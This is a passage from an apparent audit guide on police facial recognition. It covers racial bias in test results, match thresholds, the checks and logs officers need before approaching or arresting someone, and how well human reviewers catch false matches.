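Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, mention another possible cause, that Corsight had overtrained its software on Black faces. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the county's data ethics committee advised Essex Police to ask NPL and Cambridge together why their results differed. An auditor should ask whether that conversation took place and what resulted from it.

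Accounts of the Cambridge study conflict on false alerts. Jennings says the study found no disparity in incorrect identification. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with one in four participants. They add that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. That is a warning sign, but six people are too few to give a reliable rate. Both accounts might be right if some of the six errors occurred only at lower thresholds, so an auditor should ask at what threshold each error occurred.

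Essex Police also told the public that its own assessment of past deployments showed no disparity after an alert. With only four false alerts on record, that assessment could not have shown that false alerts were equally common across groups.

Essex Police's web page on live facial recognition says the Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55 as a remedy, but this could make the van's errors worse. In NPL's results, a lower threshold did not narrow the gap in recognition between Black and White volunteers, and it greatly increased false alerts for Black women. A force might accept that increase with 2,000 images on the watchlist, but with 18,000, NPL's rule would already rule out a threshold of 50.

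### The national database and the threshold that police reversed

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, covers the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. NPL used photographs of the same 401 volunteers, along with about 180,000 custody images. Cognitec's match scores run from 0 to 1.

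| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | Recognised at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 91.9% |

At a match threshold of 0.9, the system produced no false positives in any group, but it recognised Black men least often. Corsight's software, at a threshold of 55, recognised them most often, so a force cannot assume that two products will have the same pattern of errors.

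The people at risk also differ from those in a live search. A false match harms someone whose custody photograph appears in the results and who may become a suspect, but doesn't directly harm the unknown person in the probe image. Who is at risk depends partly on whom police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches when NPL weighted searches for each group equally, but 9% when it weighted them by arrest numbers.

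Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses internal documents to show that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, a change that the documents say "significantly reduces the impact of bias". The council reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%, and the documents say it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

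The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police were using, but published figures narrow the range. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test says that at the police's setting, the software would find the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. In NPL's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else. The Home Office said that the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances seem to have included the setting police used every day.

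Some of the matches lost in the drop from 56% to 14% would have been wrong, so the drop does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 cut false positives from 32.6% to 0.2%, while correct results fell only from 99.8% to 97.4%. The test used good-quality photographs, and police would probably lose more correct matches with blurred CCTV images. To justify the reversal, the council would have needed to estimate how many of the lost matches were correct and compare that number with the extra errors for each group.

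Outside oversight did not help, because the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to Bot Mutiny, police inspectors still found in November 2026 that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

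The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test of the software reports settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance". Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* gives the rates as 100% true positives and 0% false positives for every group, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale. These results are much better than those for Cognitec's software, which missed many correct matches at thresholds high enough to eliminate false positives.

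They don't prove that the groups have equal error rates. The method and images were similar to those in the earlier tests, so zero errors in a small group would again be consistent with a wide range of true error rates. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026 and says it will monitor fairness in use. An auditor should ask for results by group from that test, at the threshold the police choose and with images from real investigations.

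### A claim about groups for the van

The van's case needs to replace "do not fall disproportionately on any group" with limits that a test could show to be false. One version is:

> At the approved threshold, with 18,000 images on the list, the false alert rate is no higher than 1 in 2,000 for each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). The share of listed people whom the system recognises differs by less than ten percentage points between any two groups. An independent test supports each limit with 95% confidence. In the test, 600 people from each group walk past the camera once. The test list has 180,000 images, with the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnic groups as the real list.

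The testers would run the video twice, as NPL did, to measure both rates.

If none of the 600 people in a group causes a false alert, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the group's false alert rate of 1 in 200 with the test list, or 1 in 2,000 with the van's list. One false alert would raise the limit for the van's list to about 1 in 1,270, and the claim would fail. The force could allow for one false alert by recruiting about 950 people from each group.

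The limit of 1 in 2,000 is twice as strict as the College's guide but five times the average rate that the van's budget allows. If 1,000 Black women pass the van each Saturday, the limit would permit five false alerts among them in ten Saturdays, though the budget of 20 for the whole crowd would still apply. The authorising officer has to defend the choice of limit, preferably after asking people from the groups most at risk. A limit of 1 in 5,000, twice the average rate, would require testing 1,500 people from each group without a false alert.

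The ten-point limit for recognition is an equivalence test. With 600 people in each group and recognition near 85%, the measured gap would have to be below about 6.6 points to pass. A pass would rule out a gap as large as the one in the Cambridge study, though the system could still favour one group slightly.

Software like Corsight's might well fail the first limit. At a threshold of 60 and with NPL's balanced list, it could be expected to produce about two false alerts among 600 Black women. If it did fail, the force could raise the threshold or shorten the watchlist. With only 5,000 images on the real list, even five false alerts in a group of 600 would be within the limit of 1 in 2,000.

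The testers should also publish results by age. At a setting of 50, NPL's volunteers aged 21 to 29 had a false alert rate of 1.77%, more than three times the average. Only ten people caused all the false alerts at that setting, so this may largely be the same finding as the one about Black women.

A test of 3,600 people would be nine times the size of NPL's, and one force is unlikely to pay for it alone. Forces that use the same software could share the cost and rerun the recordings against lists that match their own, much as NPL has reused its 2022 recordings for different products. Until such a test is done, the van's assurance case should give the limit that current evidence supports and record the missing test as an open defeater, a specific reason why the claim might be false.

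## Setting and logging the conditions for each action

A false alert does a passer-by little harm until someone acts on it. The van's third subclaim is that officers approach, detain or arrest a person only after they have met and logged the set of conditions for that step, called an action gate, and that they never arrest on a match alone.

### Four gates for the van

An officer who receives an alert has to decide whether the passer-by is the person on the list, and whether police have grounds to act against that person. A match is evidence only about the passer-by's identity. The grounds depend on the court record or crime report behind the entry, which may be out of date even when the match is good.

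The conditions below use a threshold of 60, which fits the van's error budget. The time limits are invented, and a police force would have to rehearse them on its own streets.

| Gate | Conditions | Evidence beyond the match | Who decides | Time limit | If a condition is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | The score is at least 60 and the list entry is current. The operator and an engagement officer separately judge that the two pictures show the same person. | Clothing and position confirm that the officer is looking at the person in the probe image. The height, age and marks on the entry do not rule that person out. | The engagement officer | 60 seconds from the alert | Nobody approaches. The alert closes and the person walks on. |
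| Identity check | The officer has explained the reason for the stop and said that the person need not answer. | One item other than a face, such as a document, a date of birth that fits the record, or a tattoo | The engagement officer | Five minutes | The officer apologises, hands over a reference number and lets the person go. |
| Detention | The officer can name a legal power and the facts that satisfy it. | The item from the identity check, and whatever facts the power requires | The engagement officer, with a sergeant's agreement by radio | Ten minutes, or less if the law sets a shorter limit | The officer tells the person that they are free to leave. |
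| Arrest | The officer has confirmed the person's identity without relying on the face, and the arrest is necessary. | For code W, the court's record that the warrant is still in force. For code S, the evidence in the crime report against the named person. | The arresting officer, with a sergeant's logged agreement | Record checks no more than 15 minutes old | No arrest. The investigator receives a note of the sighting. |

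The approach gate includes a check that the officer has found the right person in the crowd, because a correct alert can still lead staff to the wrong one. Warren Rajah was shopping at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London when three members of staff looked from a phone to his face, took his shopping and told him to leave. The alert was about someone else. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's called it "a case of the wrong person being approached in store" and said the technology was not at fault. That may be true, but no test of matching accuracy would detect this kind of failure. The gate's time limit also helps, because a person walks about 80 metres in a minute, and after that the officer is increasingly likely to pick someone else in similar clothes.

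British police have no general power to hold someone while checking who that person is. The conditions for detention will therefore often not be met, and the officer will go straight from the identity check to either making an arrest or apologising. Refusing to answer or to give fingerprints does not count as evidence that the match is right, so the van's officers could not threaten to arrest anyone for refusing, which London officers did to Shaun Thompson.

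Under these rules, a wanted person could avoid arrest by carrying no papers, saying nothing and walking away. The law would sometimes let an officer arrest on less evidence than the van's rules require. To reduce the number of people who escape this way, staff should add distinguishing marks to a list entry whenever police records contain them.

Officers should not arrest anyone for being missing, so an entry with code M (missing person) goes no further than the identity check. The officer then follows the force's procedure for people at risk. If the second reviewer does not respond in time, an officer may still approach someone listed under code M and ask whether they are all right, because asking the wrong person does less harm than losing sight of a missing child.

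### When identity papers cannot clear a suspect

In a live search, a passport can correct a wrong match by proving that the passer-by is not the listed person. It can't do this after a retrospective search, because the database already holds the suspect's correct name and the open question is whether the suspect is the person in the footage. Using the live-search identity check in a retrospective workflow would therefore count against every innocent suspect, since their passport would match the name in the database.

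The arrest of Trevis Williams in New York illustrates this. In April 2025 police were investigating a man who had exposed himself in Manhattan, and a search matched an image with Williams's mug shot. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, Williams said police were looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall, but he is 6 feet 2. Police held him for two days on a charge of indecent exposure. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, said the prosecution continued even after the defence offered evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. Particle.news' *City Watchdog Urged to Probe NYPD Facial Recognition After Wrongful Arrest* reports that the charges were dismissed that July, after phone data put him elsewhere.

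Under gates like the van's, the case should have stopped before anyone contacted Williams. Witnesses misjudge height, but seldom by eight inches, so the description was a reason to close the match or at least to demand strong evidence supporting it. An identity check would have confirmed only that he was Trevis Williams. The arrest gate would have required evidence that he had been at the scene, and the phone data suggested he had not.

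His case also shows a gap in the van's table, which ends at arrest. Someone has to reconsider the earlier decision when evidence in the suspect's favour arrives later. A fifth gate could require a senior officer outside the investigation to review such evidence within 24 hours and send it to the prosecutor with a written recommendation.

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, seem to have skipped the steps between a search and an arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the arrests to police who treated candidates (the similar faces that a search returns) as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest. That skips comparing the candidate with the suspect's description and searching for evidence at the scene, the steps most likely to have cleared an innocent person.

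A simple test for the arrest gate is to cross out the match and see what evidence remains. If the suspect was on the van's list under code S, the match only helped officers find them, and the crime report still contains the evidence that made police suspect them. If police identified the suspect through a retrospective search, there may be no other evidence.

### Why a line-up after a match is weak corroboration

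Police often try to fill that gap by showing a witness the matched person's photograph among several others. If the witness picks it, that choice is not independent of the software's match. The software has searched a large collection for the face most like the offender's, so when it finds the wrong person, that person will usually look like the offender, and the resemblance can mislead the witness too.

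An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a witness looking at six photographs would pick the real offender 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because his car was nearby, and he looks no more like the offender than the other five men do, the witness has at most about a one in six chance of picking him. The witness is then at least 3.6 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one (0.6 ÷ 0.167). If software chose the innocent man because he looks like the offender, the witness might pick him half the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, an identification raises the probability of guilt to at least 78% when the car led police to him, but only to 55% when the software did.

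The identification of Robert Williams, in a case unrelated to the New York one, was even weaker. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, after a software search using a grainy surveillance image had returned his driving licence photograph. A security contractor had also picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had only watched the footage of the theft, so she was repeating the software's comparison by eye.

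Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024. Under the agreement, its police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they show a witness the person's photograph. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

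The agreement binds only Detroit. New York police arrested Trevis Williams ten months later, and the Legal Aid Society says his was one of seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition that it has seen in five years. New York City Police Department (NYPD) officials say the technology is never the sole cause of an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*. That rule is weaker than Detroit's because any other piece of evidence satisfies it, even a line-up built around the match.

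The van's gates follow the sequence used in Detroit. Evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a phone location, a fingerprint, a payment or stolen goods, must come first. A line-up may follow, but it does not count towards the arrest gate.

### Rules on paper and gates in software

A check that exists only in policy depends on people remembering it and having time for it. NYPD rules require a second member of the team to review each match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. On 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation reported that about a third of searches by the NYPD's Intelligence Division had not had the required supervisor's review. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, gives this figure and adds that the NYPD's Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 searches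 in 2025. The two figures cover different units, so the number of unreviewed searches can't be calculated as a third of 26,000. Neither figure measures how many matches were wrong.

The investigators also found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology. A force can therefore publish its rules properly and still not follow them. Michael Gerber, a deputy commissioner, had acknowledged to the city council in February 2025 that in some instances staff had not followed department policies perfectly (citymeetings.nyc, *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches*, 2025).

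Another NYPD rule covers which photographs police may search. The NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes a comparison with photographs from arrests and parole. A letter from the Legal Aid Society (2025) quotes the 2023 version, which prohibited searching other images unless one of three named senior officials approved the search in a specific case "for an articulable reason". The letter alleges that police have not always followed this rule. CaraComp reports nearly 100 approved requests to US Customs and Border Protection for searches of outside collections, apparently in a single year. These requests were approved, as the rule requires, so their number is not evidence of a breach. But approval can become routine at almost two requests a week, so an auditor would need to read the reasons given.

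British inspectors found the same problem later in the workflow. The November 2026 report from HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police in England and Wales, found investigators unaware that a match is only intelligence. According to Bot Mutiny, heavy reliance on the results led to what the inspectors called inappropriate investigative action in a small number of cases. Guidance could not control the actions of people who did not know what it required.

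The scale makes this more serious. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the inspection findings reported in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Somebody then had to decide whether to go further after each of those roughly 216,000 searches, and few may have warranted it. In Scotland, where the force had no specific policy on such searches, a review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that only about 2% of 4,006 searches in 2023–24 gave police a lead. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that investigators should usually expect a possible match to produce no lead.

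Software can enforce some of these rules. A retrospective search system can withhold a result from the investigator until a second analyst and a supervisor have each entered a decision. It can also refuse probe images that contain several faces, since inspectors found that users had uploaded such images. For the van, the software can show each alert to the operator and one engagement officer on separate screens, hide each person's answer from the other, and send the alert to other officers only if both answer yes.

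Software cannot stop an officer from approaching someone or check whether an entry under "other evidence" is true, so the later gates depend more on people. In England and Wales, a custody officer at the police station must decide whether there are grounds to hold an arrested person. The police force using the van could give that officer the arrest record with the match removed, so that the decision rests on the other evidence.

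### Blocking by default

The gate needs a default for when a reviewer is busy or the network fails. The van's gates stay closed, which blocks the action. For detention and arrest, this adds little to the law, because an officer who lacks the grounds already has no power to act.

At a threshold of 60, the van should produce about 173 correct alerts and ten false ones over ten Saturdays. If reviewers ran out of time on one alert in ten, keeping the gate closed to unreviewed alerts would let about 17 listed people walk on and prevent about one approach based on a false alert. A commander could reasonably reject that trade-off.

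But delays will probably be most common when the street is crowded and officers are rushed, which is also when a mistake is most likely. If the gate opens by itself, reviewers also have less reason to answer. The force could no longer claim that officers reject three in four false matches before approaching anyone, because some alerts would never have been checked. A better answer to the commander is to put enough reviewers on shift. If they miss the time limit on only one alert in 50, keeping the gate closed means officers miss three or four listed people in ten Saturdays, and most of those people stay on the list for the following week.

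Officers also need a way to act in an emergency. If someone on the list is attacking a shopper, they can use their ordinary powers without waiting for a reviewer. They must then log why they skipped the review, and a superintendent reviews every such entry that evening. Several entries in one day would suggest either an unusual amount of violence or misuse of the exception.

### What the log has to contain

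An auditor who was not present should be able to reconstruct each decision from its record. For comparison, Article 12(3) of the EU's AI Act sets a minimum for the logs of remote biometric identification systems from December 2027. The example below is an invented false match that both reviewers failed to catch.

| Field | Example | Required by Article 12(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | Third Saturday, 10:00 to 18:00 | Yes |
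| Software version and threshold | Version 4.2, threshold 60 | No |
| List version | Digital fingerprint of that morning's list | Yes, though only the database and not a fingerprint of its contents |
| Probe image | Picture from camera 1 at 14:06:12 | Yes, if the search led to a match |
| List entry and score | Entry 7,311, code W, score 61.2 | No |
| Reviewers | Operator at 14:06:31, engagement officer at 14:06:40 | Yes, the people who verified the result |
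| Reasons | "Same hairline and jaw, nothing against" (both reviewers) | No |
| Other evidence | Driving licence in another name; no tattoo on right hand, though the entry lists one | No |
| Action and outcome | Approach at 14:07, identity check, apology, released at 14:10 | No |

If the log held only the items that Article 12(3) requires, the auditor could establish who checked this match and against which database, but not whether somebody had lowered the threshold, why both reviewers were wrong, or whether the man was detained. Some matches may also have fewer than two reviewers. Article 14(5) of the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt police where this requirement would be disproportionate.

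The Home Office's public tables on the Holyhead trial list the watchlist size, threshold, faces seen and arrests for each deployment. They count alerts separately from interventions, so an outsider can see whether false alerts led officers to approach people. They leave out the reviewers and their reasons, which is reasonable in a public summary if a fuller log exists. The data protection regulator's audits of police forces suggest that this can't be assumed. According to Local Government Lawyer, the improvements the regulator asked for included clear records of what personal information police use and how they use it.

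A full log can still be uninformative. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) used 64 synthetic cases about software agents to test whether stored records were sufficient to show who acted in a particular decision, under what authority, and on what basis. Methods that only checked whether a trace of events existed, or whether records had the right format, gave overstated results in 75% of cases. Checking for the existence of a ledger did so in 50%. A method that examined each property separately never did, though its average accuracy was only 56%. The cases were artificial, so the percentages do not carry over to police logs, but an auditor could easily make the same mistake, for instance by ticking off a "reasons" field in which every reviewer had typed "match confirmed".

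The log also creates a privacy problem, because it contains pictures of innocent people. False alerts can be kept for only 31 days, but ten Saturdays span nine weeks, so an auditor who waited until the end would find that the pictures from the first five had been deleted. The audit therefore has to take place at least monthly. After 31 days the force can delete the picture and keep the score, times, reasons and outcome under the reference number that the officer handed over. Someone who complains later can then quote that number, whereas Rajah had to send his passport and a photograph of his face to Facewatch, the supplier of the shop's system, to establish that he was not on its list.

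### Testing whether people use the gate

The formula for the chance of a false match on a long list also works for sampling a log. If a share p of records skipped a gate, a random sample of n records has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of including at least one of them. For p = 5% and n = 59, the result is just over 95%. Common faults need much smaller samples, and rare ones much larger:

| Share of records that skip the gate | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
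|---|---|
| One in three | 8 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A supervisor at the NYPD's Intelligence Division who pulled ten searches at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one without the required review. Reviews were missing so often that either nobody was making even this small check or nobody was acting on the results.

An auditor who finds no skipped gate in 59 records can conclude only that the true share of records with one is probably below 5%. For the van, that would be fewer than ten of its 183 or so alerts, and an auditor could read them all instead. For the 291,341 retrospective searches, 5% would be more than 14,500, so a national audit needs a larger sample, with separate samples for individual forces.

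The auditor has to define what counts as a skipped gate before drawing the sample. An empty reviewer field counts. So should an approval that came after the approach, two decisions from the same login, and a comparison that took one second. An auditor who decides this after seeing the records will be tempted to excuse the awkward ones.

A sample from the log cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. HMICFRS found that police did not always record their use of retrospective search, and CaraComp points out that someone could become a suspect without any record of why. The auditor therefore also needs to use records kept outside the log. For the van, this means using custody records and body-worn video to identify every stop and arrest its officers made that day, then looking for the alert that led to each one. For retrospective search, it means comparing the software's automatic count of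 searches with the force's own register, and sampling arrests in which the first lead was a photograph.

The auditor should also test whether an alert can get through when the conditions for action are not met. Before the street gets busy, a staff member on the test list can walk past the camera while the second reviewer deliberately does not respond. The alert should close after 60 seconds without reaching any other officer's phone. The auditor can repeat the test with an expired list entry, with one login for both reviewers, and with the network disconnected.

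## Testing whether people can overrule a wrong match

If the log has two decisions beside every alert, the van's approach gate is working as designed. The fourth subclaim is about the quality of those decisions. Officers are supposed to reject at least three in four false matches before they approach anyone, and any officer should be able to end an encounter that began with a wrong match.

The term "human in the loop", often used for this kind of check, means only that a person is involved. Radiya-Dixit audited three British deployments and concluded that none had made sure this person was reliable. To do that, a force has to show that its reviewers can tell a wrong match from a right one, are willing to reject a wrong match the software has reported, and have the authority and time to stop any action that would follow. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson doubted the match but still kept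 him there while they checked.

Results from ordinary deployments can look good even when human review catches no wrong matches. One of Radiya-Dixit's measures is "officer precision", which for the van would be the share of people officers approach who are the right person. If reviewers accepted all 183 or so alerts expected over ten Saturdays without looking at them, officer precision would still be about 95%, because only ten should be false.

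### How well people match strangers' faces

Most people easily recognise faces they know, which may be why they overestimate how well they can compare strangers' faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office on a working day. Students came to their desks, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the student. The test was fairly easy, because the genuine photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters picked each impostor from only about 17 students of the same sex.

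Officers with longer service did no better. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature, yet on a standard test they scored 79%, against 81% for the general public. Some officers got everything right and others scored below 70%. White and colleagues suggest that passport officers don't improve with practice because they rarely find out whether a decision was correct. For the van, a training certificate or ten years' service is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer can do the job.

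Specialists compare faces more accurately than students do, on average. Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested 184 people and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs (*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, 2018). Students had an average error rate above 30%, and professional face examiners and reviewers had one below 10%, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an account by one of the researchers. Individual scores in every group ranged from no better than guessing to perfect.

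In the same experiment, averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings, and NIST announced that face recognition experts perform better with AI as a partner. The conditions differed from those in the van, which matters if a police force quotes this result. The examiner and the algorithm judged each pair separately, but the van's officers see only pairs that the software has already matched. When an alert is false, the software is wrong by definition, so a reviewer who gives its answer any weight is more likely to be wrong too. Forensic examiners may also spend weeks on a comparison, whereas the van's reviewers have 60 seconds.

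### Why false alerts are the hardest pairs to judge

The impostors in the Sydney test came from a small group of students. In contrast, a false alert comes from software that has compared thousands of passers-by with 18,000 images. The software reports only the closest resemblances, which excludes almost every pair that a person could easily tell apart.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first test on real search results. Cognitec software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Passport staff who did this work every day gave the right answer for 48% of the lists, the same as untrained people. Seven specialist examiners were right for 69%. On the same kind of test in *Diverse types of expertise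 in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023), seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76%. Choosing among eight faces is harder than judging one pair, so these figures apply more directly to retrospective search than to the van.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested a task closer to the van's. From about nine million comparisons, they took the pairs of different people that four commercial algorithms had scored highest at each of three settings. They asked 801 untrained reviewers whether each pair showed the same person. At a lenient setting, where an algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs, the reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At a strict setting, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they accepted 21%.

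A strict threshold is still worth having. Moving from the first setting to the second removes about 99% of false matches, while the share of the remaining false matches that reviewers miss rises about two and a half times. But a force can't test its reviewers at one threshold and assume they will do as well at a higher one. The van's threshold of 60 is far stricter than any in the experiment: one false alert for every 20,000 passers-by, each compared with 18,000 images, is one false match in 360 million comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expected reviewers to do even worse at settings stricter than those they tested.

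They also found that wrong acceptances varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. So if the van's software changes, the force needs to retest its reviewers as well as the software.

The rate for the van could be higher or lower than 21%. Trained reviewers would probably do better. On the other hand, the photographs were clear and front-facing, there was no time limit, and nobody told the reviewers that an algorithm had already matched the faces.

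### How an alert sways the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a computer's answer even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested for it by showing 12 pairs of faces to 376 volunteers. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they thought was an earlier decision by a computer or another person. In fact, for each pair, half of them saw "same person" and half saw "different people". When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged 19% of unlabelled pairs to be the same person, compared with 17% of pairs labelled "different people" and 25% of pairs labelled "same person".

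Two measures from signal detection theory, a method of analysing uncertain decisions, separate a reviewer's ability from their willingness to reject:

```
sensitivity = z(true matches accepted) − z(false matches accepted)

criterion   = −½ × [z(true matches accepted) + z(false matches accepted)]
```

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the two kinds of pair apart, and the criterion is how much resemblance the person requires before answering "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same" and 1.38 with "different", a gap small enough to be due to chance. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05. The volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but they required less resemblance before answering "same".

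Every alert on the van's screen in effect labels two faces as the same person. Training in comparing ears and jawlines might make operators better at telling faces apart, but it would not necessarily make them more willing to disagree with the software.

Having people commit to an answer first does not fully prevent them from following a wrong match. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the system's answer raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below that of the system alone. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell, because some people who had been right changed their minds. They switched to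 the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases where their first answer was a guess, but in only 7% where it was definite.

Shorter viewing times made people less accurate on their own and more inclined to follow the system. They did not significantly increase how often people accepted the system's errors, but each person saw only two errors at each viewing time, too few to tell whether there was an effect. The faces had also disappeared by the time people gave their final answers. The van's reviewers can look again, so they may keep a correct first answer more often.

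Information about the person on the list can mislead a reviewer more than a confidence score does. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a suspect's picture with three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. When the researchers assigned confidence scores at random, people rated the high-scoring candidate as more similar to the suspect but were no more likely to pick him. When they assigned life stories at random, 51% of those who picked anyone chose the man with similar past convictions, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The test with life stories used Black faces, the test with scores used White faces, and most participants were White, so the difference between the two results may not be due to the kind of information.

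The van's software should therefore show reviewers the two pictures first, with the height, age and distinguishing marks that could rule a person out. It should reveal the score and the reason code only after a reviewer has answered or run out of time. Officers would still learn that someone has, for example, code M before they approach, but the code would not influence the reviewer's judgement of whether the faces match.

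For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed police reviewing alerts without such precautions at six live deployments in 2018 and 2019. Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts and tried to stop someone after the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd, and 14 of the 22 they stopped were the wrong person.

Nobody checked whether the 16 rejected alerts were false. Even if all of them were, officers rejected only 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or at most 53%, which is below the three in four required in the van's assurance case. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene" and inconsistent practice among reviewers. The software was much less accurate than today's, so these figures are out of date. But if officers were inclined to act when most alerts were wrong, they are unlikely to be more sceptical now that most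 are right.

### What a second reviewer adds

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act addresses the weakness of a single reviewer. From December 2027, at least two people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and each must have the necessary "competence, training and authority". One of them may be the system's operator, and they may work for different organisations. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks such as passport gates.

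The exception for police also covers migration, border control and asylum. A mistaken match is most likely to lead to detention in these fields. The exception must come from the law, so a commander cannot decide that one reviewer is enough just because staff are busy.

The Act requires separate checks, but these are not always independent. Suppose each of the van's reviewers wrongly accepts 20% of false alerts. If their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false alerts (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, both accept 20%, and the second reviewer catches none of the first's mistakes.

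The actual rate will usually lie between these figures, even if the reviewers never confer. Suppose four in five false alerts are fairly easy to reject, and each reviewer accepts 5% of them. The remaining one in five show a close lookalike, and each reviewer accepts 80% of those. Each reviewer then accepts 20% of false alerts overall, and both accept 13% (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²), because they mostly make their mistakes on the same lookalikes.

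| How the reviewers' errors are related | False alerts that both accept | Mistaken approaches in ten Saturdays |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.4 |
| Related because some pairs are harder | 13% | 1.3 |
| Identical | 20% | 2 |

Reviewers who see each other's answers will move towards the last row. In the experiment with labels, Howard and colleagues found that a decision attributed to another person swayed volunteers as much as one attributed to a computer. They also cite earlier work in which pairs of people matching faces did no better than their better member, or did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The van's software therefore hides each reviewer's answer from the other, but this safeguard would fail if a senior officer said "that's him" over the radio.

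Two people wrongly identified Steve Talley as the robber after a series of American bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife identified him in CCTV footage, and an FBI face examiner later agreed with her. Police injured Talley during the arrest and held him for almost two months, and he lost his job and, for a time, his home, according to UNSW.

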